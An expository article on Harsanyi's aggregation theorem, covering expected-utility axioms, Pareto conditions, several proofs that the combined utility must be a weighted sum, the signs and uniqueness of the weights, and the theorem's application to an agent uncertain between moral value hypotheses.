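# Harsanyi's aggregation theorem and why combined utility functions must be weighted sums

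## Utility numbers, lotteries and the problem of combining several value functions

Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, which the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955, is a result in decision theory and welfare economics about an agent that has to act for several parties at once. It gives conditions under which the agent must rank its options by a weighted sum. This sum adds up numbers for how good an option is for each party, each multiplied by a constant for that party. Harsanyi had a society and its members in mind, but *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem* (Hänni, 2023) lists many other cases with the same structure, including a family deciding for its members, the European Union deciding for its member states, an AI agent acting for a collection of people, and a person who is unsure which of several moral theories is right.

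In the last case, the parties are rival accounts of what is valuable, not people. Suppose an agent, human or artificial, thinks either of two such accounts may be right and must act before it can settle the matter. It has 100 units of some resource, which it can spend only once, to divide between use A and use B (relief of pain and protection of wild places, say). Each account, written as a function that assigns numbers to outcomes, is a value hypothesis, and the probability the agent gives to a hypothesis is its credence. Hypothesis 1 has credence 0.6 and values only what goes to A, while hypothesis 2 has credence 0.4 and values only what goes to B. Real moral theories may not fit this form so easily; Hänni doubts, for instance, whether an ethics of duties amounts to a consistent ranking of ways the world could go.

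The agent could back the more likely hypothesis and put everything into A, divide the resource 60/40 in proportion to credence, or choose a division that is not very bad under either hypothesis. It could also multiply each hypothesis's utility for a division by its credence in that hypothesis, add the two products, and choose the division with the highest total. A combining rule is a procedure that turns several utility functions into one ranking of options, and the last of these is a weighted sum, the kind of rule that Harsanyi's theorem singles out. Whether a weighted sum ever divides the resource depends on the shapes of the two utility functions. It helps to know what the utility numbers represent before adding them, and Harsanyi took his from a particular theory of choice under risk.

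Arrow (2001), in *John C. Harsanyi*, recounts how Harsanyi grew up in Budapest, escaped from a railway station when the Nazis were about to deport his forced-labour unit, crossed the border to Austria in 1950 and ended up in Australia, where he turned to economics because the sociologists at Sydney had interests remote from his own. He later shared the 1994 Nobel prize in economics for game theory, but his papers on welfare are early ones, from 1953 and 1955. Economists had once thought of social welfare as the sum of everybody's utility. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, concedes that this idea had not withstood the criticism of the Pareto school. The economist Abram Bergson had replaced the sum with any function of people's utilities that rises when one of them rises. Harsanyi wanted to justify using the sum, which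 philosophers had not done. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Mill, Sidgwick and Hare all argued for utilitarianism but took the adding for granted.

Harsanyi's 1953 and 1955 papers both start from rational choice under risk. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, describe the 1953 note as sketching, in a few lines, an impartial observer who does not know which member of society he is and treats every position as equally likely. The 1955 paper repeats this argument and adds the aggregation theorem, which involves no such observer. Harsanyi thought the theorem revealed less about the nature of morality than the observer argument did, but rested on much weaker, "almost trivial" assumptions.

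### Lotteries and the four axioms

A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, meaning a list of what may happen with a probability for each item. For example, the agent faces a lottery if it tosses a fair coin and puts all 100 units into A on heads and all 100 into B on tails. A sure outcome, such as 50 units to each use, is a lottery in which one outcome has probability 1.

To choose among lotteries, an agent needs more than a ranking of outcomes from best to worst. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Suppose staying dry with free hands is worth 10, staying dry with an umbrella 5, and getting wet 0. An option's expected value is the sum of its outcomes' values, each multiplied by its probability. Taking the umbrella has an expected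 value of 5 and leaving it 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the same outcomes are instead worth 8, 4 and 2, their order is unchanged, but taking the umbrella has an expected value of 4 and leaving it 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it. The spacing between the numbers must therefore be meaningful, as well as their order.

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, showed that an agent's preferences among lotteries determine the relative spacing of its utility numbers if those preferences obey four axioms.

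The first, completeness, requires that for any two lotteries the agent finds one at least as good as the other. The agent with 100 units must be able to rank a sure 70–30 division against the coin toss, even if it finds them equally good. This requirement is stronger than it looks, because a sensible person might well decline to make some comparisons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of comparing two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty.

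Transitivity is easier to defend. It requires an agent that ranks lottery L no lower than M, and M no lower than N, to rank L no lower than N. Someone might violate it by liking coffee at least as much as tea, and cocoa at least as much as coffee, but tea more than cocoa. They will trade tea for coffee, trade coffee for cocoa, and then pay a small sum to get the tea back. They end up with the tea they started with and less money, and the cycle can repeat.

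By the continuity axiom, if one outcome is best, another worst and a third in between, then some lottery between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the third. People who cross a street to pick up a $10 bill accept a tiny chance of death for $10, though many of them would object to the axiom because they think no chance of dying is worth $10.

The remaining axiom is independence, and most of the later argument about Harsanyi's theorem stems from it. It requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two is preferred. For lotteries L, M and N and any probability p above zero, L is at least as good as M if and only if pL + (1 − p)N is at least as good as pM + (1 − p)N. Suppose the agent would rather put the 100 units into A than into B. Then it would also prefer "heads, 100 to A; tails, the money is lost" to "heads,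 100 to B; tails, the money is lost", because the tails outcome is the same in both. Harsanyi took his axioms from the economist Jacob Marschak, and in a note to the 1955 paper he singled out Marschak's version of independence as decisive for getting more than a ranking of options.

Independence is also the axiom people most famously violate. In a puzzle that goes back to the French economist Maurice Allais, someone draws one of 100 tickets. The safe option pays $2,400 on every ticket. The risky option pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66, and nothing on the last one. Many people choose the safe option. But when the 66 tickets are changed to pay nothing under either option, many of the same people switch to the risky one. This violates independence, because in each version the 66 tickets pay the same under both options and so should not affect the choice. The example is still discussed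 because many people find the axiom convincing and yet see nothing irrational in the switch.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when there is a function u, assigning a number to each outcome, such that the agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of u. For a lottery with outcomes x₁, x₂, … and probabilities p₁, p₂, …, the expected value is p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … . The function u is the agent's utility function. Hänni stresses that the result concerns only behaviour, so the agent need not calculate anything or have any notion of utility.

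### Reading a number off a gamble

The *Decision Theory* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses three holiday destinations to show how to find utility numbers. A traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. The traveller chooses between a sure trip to Bangkok and a gamble between the other two, and we vary the odds until the options seem equally good. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, and we set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, then Bangkok's utility is 3/4. If the traveller would give up Bangkok for a gamble with only a small chance of Cardiff, Bangkok's utility would be close to Amsterdam's.

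Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use substitution to explain why numbers obtained in this way obey the expected-value formula (their example uses fruit instead of cities). Suppose the traveller finds another city, Dublin, exactly as good as a gamble with a 1/4 chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam. Independence allows us to replace each city in a coin toss between Bangkok and Dublin with the gamble that matches it. The chance of Cardiff is then half of 3/4 plus half of 1/4, which is 1/2. The coin toss therefore has utility 1/2, the average of 3/4 and 1/4. The argument uses only the axioms and the ordinary multiplication and addition of probabilities.

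The choice of 0 and 1 for the endpoints was arbitrary. If we put Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5 instead, Bangkok gets 4, which is again three quarters of the way up. The new function is u′ = 4u + 1, and it ranks every lottery as the old one did. In general, we can multiply a utility function by any positive constant and add any constant without changing any preference, much as we can switch a thermometer from Celsius to Fahrenheit. The zero and the unit are conventions, but the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities stay the same.

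So the numbers do not support comparisons between people. Two travellers may rank all the cities and all the gambles among them identically, with Cardiff first, even though one would love to go there and the other merely dislikes it less than the rest. In one of his notes from 1955, Harsanyi made the same observation about people with identical preferences under risk.

An agent with credence 0.6 in one value hypothesis and 0.4 in another has the same problem. If "everything to A" scores 1 on hypothesis 1 and 0 on hypothesis 2, and "everything to B" scores the reverse, then A's credence-weighted total is 0.6 and B's is 0.4. Rescaling hypothesis 2 to run from 0 to 10 leaves its ranking of lotteries unchanged but raises B's total to 4, so B now beats A. The unit for each hypothesis's utility can therefore change which option has the higher total, and the hypothesis's preferences do not fix that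 unit.

### Linear and concave utility

Under Hypothesis 1, utility depends only on how many units go to A, but the utility function can take different shapes. If it is linear, as in u(a) = a/100, each further unit adds the same amount, so 25 units have utility 0.25 and 50 units have 0.5. If it is concave, each further unit adds less than the one before. With u(a) = √(a/100), for example, 25 units have utility 0.5, 50 units have about 0.71, and all 100 have 1, so the first 25 units add as much as the remaining 75.

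The idea behind concavity dates back to at least 1738, when the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli argued that an extra ducat is worth less to a person the richer they are. It may therefore make sense for a rich man, but not a pauper, to pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of winning 20,000.

Bernoulli's claim is about how much good money does. For von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility numbers, concavity describes only how the agent gambles, because the numbers are derived from its preferences between gambles. Suppose an agent that is certain of hypothesis 1 has 49 units safely in A and is offered a fair coin toss between 100 units and none. If its utility is linear, it accepts, because the toss is as good as a sure 50. If its utility is the square root, the toss is only as good as a sure 25, so it refuses, and would refuse even if it had only 26 units. For such a utility function, "concave"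 and "averse to risk in units of the resource" describe the same preferences. Any agent that obeys the axioms is neutral towards risk in utility itself, since it ranks lotteries only by expected utility.

Suppose someone prefers a sure $500 to an even chance of $1,000 or nothing. Then ½U(1000) + ½U(0) is less than U(500), and rearranging gives U(1000) − U(500) < U(500) − U(0). Mongin and Pivato regard the second inequality as only a restatement of the first, which carries information about the person's attitude to risk and none about strength of feeling. In their view, it is therefore a mistake, though an easy one, to conclude from it that the second $500 pleases this person less than the first. Harsanyi and his critics disagreed about whether some further assumption could justify that conclusion.

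### Pareto conditions, ex ante and ex post

The remaining step is to link the component utility functions to the combined one. The usual conditions for this link are named after Vilfredo Pareto and come in three strengths.

Harsanyi's theorem itself assumes Pareto indifference, which means that if two lotteries have the same expected utility under every component utility function, they also have the same expected utility under the combined one. In the example of the 100 units, if both hypotheses are linear, a sure 50–50 division has utility 0.5 on each. A coin toss between everything to A and everything to B also has expected utility 0.5 on each. By Pareto indifference, the agent must then be indifferent between the two.

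Under weak Pareto, if every component utility function strictly ranks one lottery above another, the combined one does too. If utility on both hypotheses is instead the square root of the share, the even division has utility 0.71 on each hypothesis and the coin toss still has 0.5, so weak Pareto requires the agent to prefer the even division.

Strong Pareto also covers cases where two lotteries are equal on some components. If one lottery is at least as good as another on every component, and better on at least one, the combined function must rank it higher. For example, one option gives 60 units to A and 40 to B, while another gives 60 to A and 30 to B and wastes ten. The two are equal on hypothesis 1, so weak Pareto does not apply, but strong Pareto requires the combined function to rank the first option higher.

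Pareto indifference does not rule out negative weights. Hänni points out that an agent whose utility function is the negative of the components' sum also satisfies it, although such an agent works against everyone it acts for. Harsanyi remarked in a note that a formal guarantee against negative weights takes one more postulate. Hänni also suspects that the condition is only safe where each component concerns somebody's own welfare. That doubt matters for value hypotheses, which are about what is valuable and need not concern anyone's welfare.

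All three conditions, as stated, compare lotteries, which can be judged before the result is known (ex ante) or after (ex post). Ex ante, the coin toss gives each hypothesis an even chance of getting all 100 units. Ex post, one hypothesis has all 100 units and the other has none, however the coin fell. The even division is the same from both standpoints. The Pareto conditions above are therefore ex ante conditions, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk cite several philosophers who accept them for sure outcomes but reject them for lotteries.

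For the agent with two hypotheses, "after" means after the coin lands, not after the agent finds out which hypothesis is right, which may never happen.

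## What Harsanyi proved, and how the proof works

Take a finite list of outcomes and a finite list of component utility functions, u₁ to uₘ, which may represent people's preferences or rival value hypotheses. An agent acts for all of them and has a utility function W of its own. Harsanyi's theorem has three premises:

1. Each component's ranking of lotteries satisfies the expected-utility axioms, and u₁ to uₘ represent those rankings.
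2. The agent's ranking of lotteries satisfies the same axioms, and W represents it.
3. Pareto indifference holds, so two lotteries with the same expected utility under every component also have the same expected utility under W.

It follows that there are constants c₀, c₁, …, cₘ such that, for every outcome x,

W(x) = c₀ + c₁u₁(x) + c₂u₂(x) + … + cₘuₘ(x).

The weights c₁ to cₘ are the same for every outcome. The constant c₀ adds the same amount to every option, so it never affects a choice. The equation holds for lotteries as well as sure outcomes because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values.

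Weymark (1994), in *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem with Alternative Pareto Principles*, points out that Pareto indifference is the only link the theorem requires between the components and the combined function. Harsanyi did not assume that the agent adds utilities, that it is impartial, or that units of utility are comparable across components. The converse of the theorem follows immediately, because two lotteries that tie under every component also tie under any weighted sum of the components. So an agent that satisfies the first two premises obeys Pareto indifference if and only if it maximizes a weighted sum.

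### Two programmes and four outcomes

Suppose an agent with two value hypotheses funds two programmes, one to relieve pain and one to protect wild places. Each programme either succeeds or fails, so there are four possible outcomes. Under hypothesis 1, an outcome has utility 1 if the pain programme succeeds and 0 if it fails. Under hypothesis 2, an outcome has utility 1 if the wild places programme succeeds and 0 if it fails.

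| Outcome | u₁ | u₂ | u₁ × u₂ | 0.6u₁ + 0.4u₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only wild places | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Only pain relief | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Both fail | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To take both hypotheses into account, one might let W be the product u₁ × u₂, which is high only when both utilities are high. In one coin toss, both programmes succeed on heads and both fail on tails. In another, only pain relief succeeds on heads and only the wild places programme succeeds on tails. Each programme has an even chance of success in both tosses, so both tosses have expected utility 0.5 under each hypothesis. Under the product, however, the first toss has expected utility 0.5 and the second has 0. The agent therefore strongly prefers the first toss, even though the two are equally good under both hypotheses.

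The problem gets worse if we replace the first toss with a lottery in which both programmes succeed with probability 0.1 and otherwise both fail. The lottery's expected utility under the product is 0.1, which still beats the second toss at 0. But under each hypothesis, the lottery's expected utility is 0.1 and the second toss's is 0.5. An agent that maximizes the product will therefore give up four fifths of the expected utility under each hypothesis just to make the two programmes succeed or fail together. Some writers on moral uncertainty think an agent should care about balance between its hypotheses, and they argue for accepting some loss of this kind.

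With the weighted sum in the last column, both coin tosses have expected utility 0.5. In general, Pareto indifference requires the two tosses to tie, and they tie exactly when

W(both) + W(neither) = W(only pain relief) + W(only wild places).

That equation proves the theorem for these four outcomes. Let c₀ be W(neither), let c₁ be what W gains when pain relief alone succeeds, and let c₂ be what it gains when the wild places alone succeed. The equation gives W(both) = c₀ + c₁ + c₂, so W is a weighted sum of the two utilities plus a constant. The larger of the two utilities violates the equation, because the left side is 1 + 0 and the right side is 1 + 1. The smaller of the two also violates it, since it has the same values as the product.

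### The projection proof

With more outcomes and components, there may be no such set of four, and the proof needs a little geometry. The version below is Hänni's, adapted from one the economist Peter Hammond published in 1992.

With the outcomes in a fixed order, each utility function can be written as a list of numbers, one for each outcome. In the order of the table, u₁ is (1, 0, 1, 0), u₂ is (1, 1, 0, 0) and their product is (1, 0, 0, 0). A lottery is a list of probabilities in the same order. Its expected utility is the dot product of its list and the utility function's list, which is found by multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results. Two lists, or vectors, are at right angles when their dot product is zero.

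The vectors that can be built from the constant vector (1, 1, …, 1) and the component utility functions, by multiplying them by constants and adding, are exactly the functions of the form c₀ + c₁u₁ + … + cₘuₘ. The theorem is the claim that W is one of them. W can always be written as r + w, where r is the vector of this form closest to W and w is the remainder. Just as the shortest line from a point to a tabletop meets the table at a right angle, w is at right angles to the constant vector and to every uᵢ. If w is zero, then W equals r and the theorem is true.

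For the product rule, r is (¾, ¼, ¼, −¼), which equals −¼ + ½u₁ + ½u₂. The remainder w is (¼, −¼, −¼, ¼), a quarter of the vector (1, −1, −1, 1). Moving probability in this direction makes "both succeed" and "both fail" more likely and the two mixed outcomes less likely, by equal amounts.

The proof then uses w to construct two lotteries. The first is the uniform lottery μ, which gives each of the n outcomes probability 1/n. The second is ν = μ + εw, where ε is a small positive number. The entries of ν add up to 1 because w is at right angles to the constant vector, so the entries of w add up to zero. If ε is small enough, no entry of ν is negative, because every probability in μ is above zero. So ν is also a lottery. Each component has the same expected utility under μ and ν, since the change for component i is ε times the dot product of uᵢ and w, which is zero.

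So μ and ν have the same expected value under every component, and by Pareto indifference the same must hold under W. The change in W's expected value is ε times the dot product of W and w, so this dot product is zero. Since W = r + w and r is at right angles to w, the dot product equals the sum of the squares of w's entries. That sum is zero only if w is zero, so W equals r, which is a weighted sum of the components plus a constant.

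The product rule violates Pareto indifference, which the argument relies on. With ε = 0.4, the uniform lottery (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) becomes (0.35, 0.15, 0.15, 0.35). Each programme still succeeds with probability 0.5, but the product's expected value rises from 0.25 to 0.35. Hänni describes w as a direction that the collective would care about though none of its members would, and Pareto indifference rules out such directions.

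### Goods received together and goods received separately

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's proof uses only coin tosses and substitution, so readers can follow it without linear algebra. In their example, an agent gives Ann and Bob a piece of fruit each. Both like bananas best and coconuts least, so a banana has utility 1 for each of them and a coconut 0. Suppose an apple has utility 0.8 for Ann and a strawberry has utility 0.5 for Bob. The agent's utility is 0 when both get coconuts and 1 when both get bananas. The task is to find x, the agent's utility for giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry.

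We can again compare two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob the strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. In the second, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob the strawberry. In both tosses, Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. Each of them is therefore indifferent between the tosses, so by unanimity the agent must be too, even though the two good outcomes come together in the first toss and separately in the second.

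The next step is to find the utility of giving a good to one person alone. Suppose the agent gives utility 0.6 to a banana for Ann and a coconut for Bob. Ann thinks her apple exactly as good as a 0.8 chance of a banana and a coconut otherwise, and Bob gets a coconut either way. By Pareto indifference, the agent must therefore value an apple for Ann and a coconut for Bob the same as a 0.8 chance of the banana outcome and a 0.2 chance of two coconuts, which have utility 0. Its utility is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Similarly, if the agent gives utility 0.4 to a banana for Bob and a coconut for Ann, and Bob thinks a strawberry as good as a 0.5 chance of a banana, then a strawberry for Bob and a coconut for Ann has utility 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

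The second toss is then worth half of 0.48 plus half of 0.2, which is 0.34. The first is worth half of x, because its other outcome is worth 0. Since the tosses are equally good, x is 0.68, which is the weighted sum 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5.

The weights 0.6 and 0.4 measure how good the agent considers a banana for one person alone, on a scale from two coconuts to two bananas. They must add up to 1, because repeating the comparison of tosses with bananas in place of the apple and the strawberry gives the same equation as for the two programmes.

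### What each premise contributes

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk trace the additive form mainly to expected utility theory, where it comes from the rules for adding and multiplying probabilities. Pareto indifference connects the agent's evaluation to the components. We can check what each premise contributes by removing them one at a time.

If we drop only Pareto indifference, the agent can maximize the expected product of the two utilities, as above, or the expected value of any other function of outcomes. Its preferences still satisfy every expected utility axiom but have no fixed relation to the hypotheses.

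The agent could instead keep Pareto indifference and give up the expected-utility axioms for its own ranking. For example, it could calculate a lottery's expected utility under each hypothesis and then multiply the two results. Both coin tosses over the programmes now get 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, as Pareto indifference requires, and no weighted sum gives the same ranking. But success for pain relief alone and success for the wild places alone each score 0 under this rule, while a toss between them scores 0.25. This violates independence, which implies that a toss between two equally good outcomes is no better than either. Rules that deliberately give up independence have well-known defenders, starting with the economist Peter Diamond.

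The projection proof uses the premise about the components in one step. The shift along w leaves every component indifferent only because each component ranks lotteries by expected utility, which is a dot product. If one of them instead ranked lotteries by, say, their worst possible outcome, it might not be indifferent between two lotteries with equal expected utilities. Pareto indifference would then not apply to those lotteries, and W could prefer one to the other.

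### The signs of the weights

Pareto indifference allows negative weights, so W could be u₁ − 0.5u₂. Success of both programmes is then worth 0.5 and success of pain relief alone is worth 1, so the agent hopes that the wild places will be lost. In *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, d'Aspremont and Mongin count negative weights among the reasons economists have doubted that the theorem supports utilitarianism, and add that a stronger Pareto condition easily rules them out.

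Pivato's *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem* condenses several theorems that Weymark published in 1991 and shows how different conditions determine the signs of the weights. Semistrong Pareto requires that if one lottery is at least as good as another under every component, the agent also finds it at least as good. Under this condition, the weights are non-negative. The agent above violates it, because success of both programmes is at least as good as success of pain relief alone under both hypotheses, yet the agent ranks it lower. An agent with W = u₁ satisfies the condition, since it ignores the wild places but doesn't work against them. Strong Pareto excludes that agent too. Success of both programmes is strictly better than success of pain relief alone under hypothesis 2 and no worse under hypothesis 1, so the agent must prefer it, and the weight on u₂ must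 be positive.

That reasoning relied on two outcomes that differ under only one hypothesis, but Hänni's proof for non-negative weights does not need such a pair. It starts with the set of all functions that equal a constant plus a weighted sum of the components with non-negative weights. If W were not in this set, a flat surface would separate W from it, and there would be a direction v, perpendicular to that surface, along which W decreases and no component does. The constant vector and its negative are both in the set, so the entries of v sum to zero, and shifting the uniform lottery slightly along v gives another lottery. That lottery would be at least as good as the uniform one under every component but worse for the agent, which semistrong Pareto forbids.

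Weak Pareto, which covers only cases where every component strictly prefers the same lottery, also leads to non-negative weights, provided at least one such case exists. Suppose every component finds L at least as good as M. Mix L with a small chance of the better lottery from that case, and mix M with the same chance of the worse one. Every component now strictly prefers the first mixture, so the agent must too. As the chance shrinks to zero, the agent must still find L at least as good as M. If the components are directly opposed, so that a gain for one is always a loss for another, weak Pareto never applies and so doesn't constrain the agent. Hänni derives Pareto indifference from strong Pareto using a similar condition, that for some pair of lotteries all the components weakly agree and at least one has a strict preference.

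The result on signs establishes only that suitable weights exist. If two hypotheses have the same utility function, then 2u₁ and 3u₁ − u₂ are the same function W. An agent with that W satisfies strong Pareto, even though the second expression contains a negative weight.

Harsanyi strengthened his Pareto condition over the years. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, he assumed only Pareto indifference in his 1955 paper, used a condition of intermediate strength in his 1977 book, and adopted the strong version only in 1992.

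### When the weights are unique

The last example shows that the weights need not be unique, and the agent with 100 units to divide between A and B is a less artificial case. Suppose that both of its hypotheses are linear and that it must spend all 100 units. Then u₁ + u₂ = 1 in every outcome, so 0.6u₁ + 0.4u₂ is the same function as 0.4 + 0.2u₁, in which hypothesis 2 has weight zero, and as u₁ + 0.8u₂ − 0.4. The function determines only that the weight on hypothesis 1 exceeds the weight on hypothesis 2 by 0.2.

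The ambiguity disappears if the agent can also waste some of the resource. Giving 50 units to each use is as good under hypothesis 1 as giving 50 to A and throwing 50 away, but the two differ under hypothesis 2. How strongly the agent prefers one to the other therefore shows how much weight it gives hypothesis 2. Wasting A's 50 units instead of B's shows the weight it gives hypothesis 1. These comparisons are possible under a condition called Independent Prospects. For each component, there must be a pair of lotteries that differ in expected utility for that component and for no other.

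If Independent Prospects holds, two different sets of weights cannot give the same W. If they did, subtracting one equation from the other would leave a weighted sum of the components that has the same value in every outcome, with the differences between the weights as its coefficients. Independent Prospects provides a pair of lotteries that differ only in the expected value of the first component. Every other term is the same for both lotteries, so the first component's coefficient must be zero, which means that its two weights are equal. The same argument applies to each of the other components. The agent's preferences don't fix W's unit, so the weights are unique up to a common positive factor.

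For value hypotheses this condition can easily fail. Suppose an agent gives some credence to a third hypothesis, on which relief of pain and protection of wild places matter equally, so that u₃ = ½u₁ + ½u₂. No pair of lotteries differs under u₃ alone, because two lotteries that are equal under u₁ and u₂ are also equal under u₃. Weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 give exactly the same W as weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so an observer could not tell from the agent's choices whether it gives the third hypothesis any credence.

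Even when the weights are unique, Harsanyi's theorem does not explain why they have the values they do. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, note that the theorem does not identify the weights, and they add axioms that do. These axioms lead to equal weights on utilities that each run from 0 to 1. Whether that or any other scale is right is a separate dispute.

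### One set of utility functions or all of them

The theorem concerns one agent and one fixed list of component utility functions. If one of the functions changes, the theorem applies separately to the new list and does not require the new weights to match the old ones. For example, an agent could give hypothesis 1 a weight of 0.6 when the competing hypothesis concerns wild places and 0.1 when the competing hypothesis concerns works of art.

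Classical utilitarianism gives everybody the same weight, whatever their utilities are. Harsanyi claimed in 1977 to have derived the average form of Bentham's rule from his theorem, but Coulhon and Mongin (1989), in *Social Choice Theory in the Case of Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities*, reply that he could not have done so. The requirement that people's identities make no difference involves swapping their utility functions and seeing whether the verdict changes, so it cannot be expressed with the theorem's single list of utility functions.

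Their remedy is to study a rule that assigns a combined function W to every possible list of component functions. They strengthen Pareto indifference by requiring that W's value for a lottery depend only on the numbers the components give it, not on which lottery or list the numbers come from. A single function F therefore turns any row of component utilities into a value of W. Because the rule covers every list, any two rows of numbers can come from two lotteries under the same list. Mixing those lotteries mixes their rows in the same proportions, and also their W-values, because W is an expected utility. So F's value at a mixture of two rows is the same mixture of its values at each row, and any function with this property is a constant plus a weighted sum of the numbers in the row. The weights belong to F, so they are the same for every list. If swapping the components must make no difference,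 the weights are equal.

Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, reached the same conclusion from conditions that are more standard in social choice theory. He considers this result an answer to the economist Amartya Sen's complaint that Harsanyi's weights depend on the particular utilities. The result requires at least three outcomes that are not mixtures of one another, a requirement he calls benign.

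An agent with competing value hypotheses has reason to use constant but unequal weights. If its credence is 0.6 in hypothesis 1 and 0.4 in hypothesis 2, swapping the two utility functions should change what it does.

### The gap in Harsanyi's own proof

Harsanyi's theorem is true, but his argument for it was incomplete. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, his 1955 and 1977 proofs are essentially the same and rest on a lemma. If lottery A has, say, half the utility of lottery B on every component's scale, then it also has half the utility of B on the agent's scale. To see why, suppose every scale has its zero at the same lottery, Z. A half chance of B, and otherwise Z, then has half the utility of B on every scale, including the agent's. A matches this mixture on every component's scale, so by Pareto indifference the agent must value the two equally.

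The lemma covers utilities that all shrink or grow together. Harsanyi also had to break a result into separate contributions, as in the case of Ann and Bob. Splitting utilities of 0.8 and 0.5 this way requires one lottery that gives the first person 0.8 and the second 0, and another that gives the first person 0 and the second 0.5. The three premises don't guarantee that such lotteries exist. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe the missing assumption as the free recombination of people's outcomes, while d'Aspremont and Mongin identify it as Independent Prospects, which Harsanyi used without stating.

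When the hypotheses are linear, the agent that must spend all 100 units has no option that changes u₁ without changing u₂, so Harsanyi's argument cannot start. The theorem still holds for this agent. All lotteries with the same expected amount for A have equal expected utility under both hypotheses, so by Pareto indifference W can depend only on that expected amount, and it must do so linearly. The projection proof also applies, because it only makes small changes to the uniform lottery and does not require a lottery with particular utilities.

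In 1983 the philosopher Michael Resnik pointed out the unstated assumption in a paper whose title mentions a restriction on Harsanyi's theorem. He was right about the proof, but the theorem holds without the restriction. Zoltan Domotor had published a proof without it in 1979, and Kim Border had written another in unpublished notes in 1981. Fishburn's *On Harsanyi's utilitarian cardinal welfare theorem* (1984), which cites Resnik, gives a very general proof. Border's *More on Harsanyi's utilitarian cardinal welfare theorem* (1985) uses only a separating surface, the device Hänni uses for the signs. Coulhon and Mongin, who call Resnik's cases "alleged counterexamples", then added a shorter proof and found a mistake in Harsanyi's 1977 version.

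Their approach shows why the extra assumption is unnecessary. Each lottery corresponds to a point whose coordinates are its expected utilities under the components. Any two lotteries can be mixed, so the points form a convex set, one that contains the straight line between any two of its members. By Pareto indifference, lotteries at the same point have the same W, so W is a function on this set, and it respects mixing. Harsanyi's assumption makes the set as broad as the number of components allows, but Coulhon and Mongin proved that a function that respects mixing is a constant plus a weighted sum on any convex set, however thin. For the agent that must spend everything, the set is the line from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The values of W at the two ends fix it everywhere between them, and many different pairs of weights reproduce it, so the weights are not unique.

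Gustafsson and Kowalczyk keep the assumption in their own proof. They think it is harmless in ethics, which may consider any logically possible situation, including one where Ann has her apple and Bob has only a coconut. This is convincing for people, but less so for value hypotheses. These all apply to the same outcomes and may overlap so much, as the compromise hypothesis does, that no possible outcome separates them. For an agent with such hypotheses, the proofs that apply are those from linear algebra.

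Hammond's 1992 proof was part of the same effort to simplify, and Weymark surveyed the series in 1991 and 1994. Harsanyi first stated the missing assumption explicitly in 1992, though Domotor had shown in 1979 that he did not need it.

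## The view that an agent unsure of its values must maximize a weighted average of them

Many writers in moral philosophy and AI hold that an agent unsure of its values should rank its options by a weighted average of their utilities under its different hypotheses about those values, even though it is not acting for several parties. Some argue for this by treating uncertainty about values like uncertainty about the weather, and others by putting hypotheses in the place of Harsanyi's individuals.

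### Doubt about values as ordinary uncertainty

In *Uncertain Values*, Riedener (2021) imagines that Raphael has a pill that may be a painkiller or a lethal poison, and that his friend Martha has a mild headache. The pill is in fact a painkiller, so in one sense it would be better to give it to her, but given what he knows it would be reckless. In a second case, the pill certainly works, and Raphael can give it either to Martha or to a donkey, Baldwin, who is in much greater pain. Raphael is unsure whether animal pain counts for less than human pain. Riedener thinks we can again ask which choice is better given this doubt, whether or not animal pain does count for less. Raphael can't avoid the question by waiting until he is certain, because waiting is also a choice.

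Anyone who accepts the parallel can use the ordinary formula for expected utility. Suppose an agent has credences p₁ to pₘ in hypotheses with utility functions u₁ to uₘ, and considers a lottery L that leads to outcome x with probability L(x). If its choice has no bearing on which hypothesis is right, then the chance that hypothesis i is right and x happens is pᵢL(x), and x is then worth uᵢ(x). The expected utility is the sum of pᵢL(x)uᵢ(x) over all hypotheses and outcomes. If we add over outcomes first, we get

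p₁E[u₁] + p₂E[u₂] + … + pₘE[uₘ],

where E[uᵢ] is the lottery's expected utility under hypothesis i. If we add over hypotheses first, we get the expected value of the single function p₁u₁ + … + pₘuₘ. The order of addition makes no difference, so this argument needs no theorem about aggregation.

Suppose Raphael has credence 0.8 that animal pain counts for very little. If that is true, helping Martha is better by 1 unit, and if it is false, helping Baldwin is better by 10. Weighted by credence, the case for Martha is worth 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 and the case for Baldwin 0.2 × 10 = 2, so Baldwin gets the pill, although Raphael thinks Martha probably should. Under the rule philosophers call My Favourite Theory, Raphael would follow the most probable hypothesis and give Martha the pill, however much worse the donkey's pain became. The weighted calculation assumes that the two hypotheses share a unit, which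 many philosophers deny.

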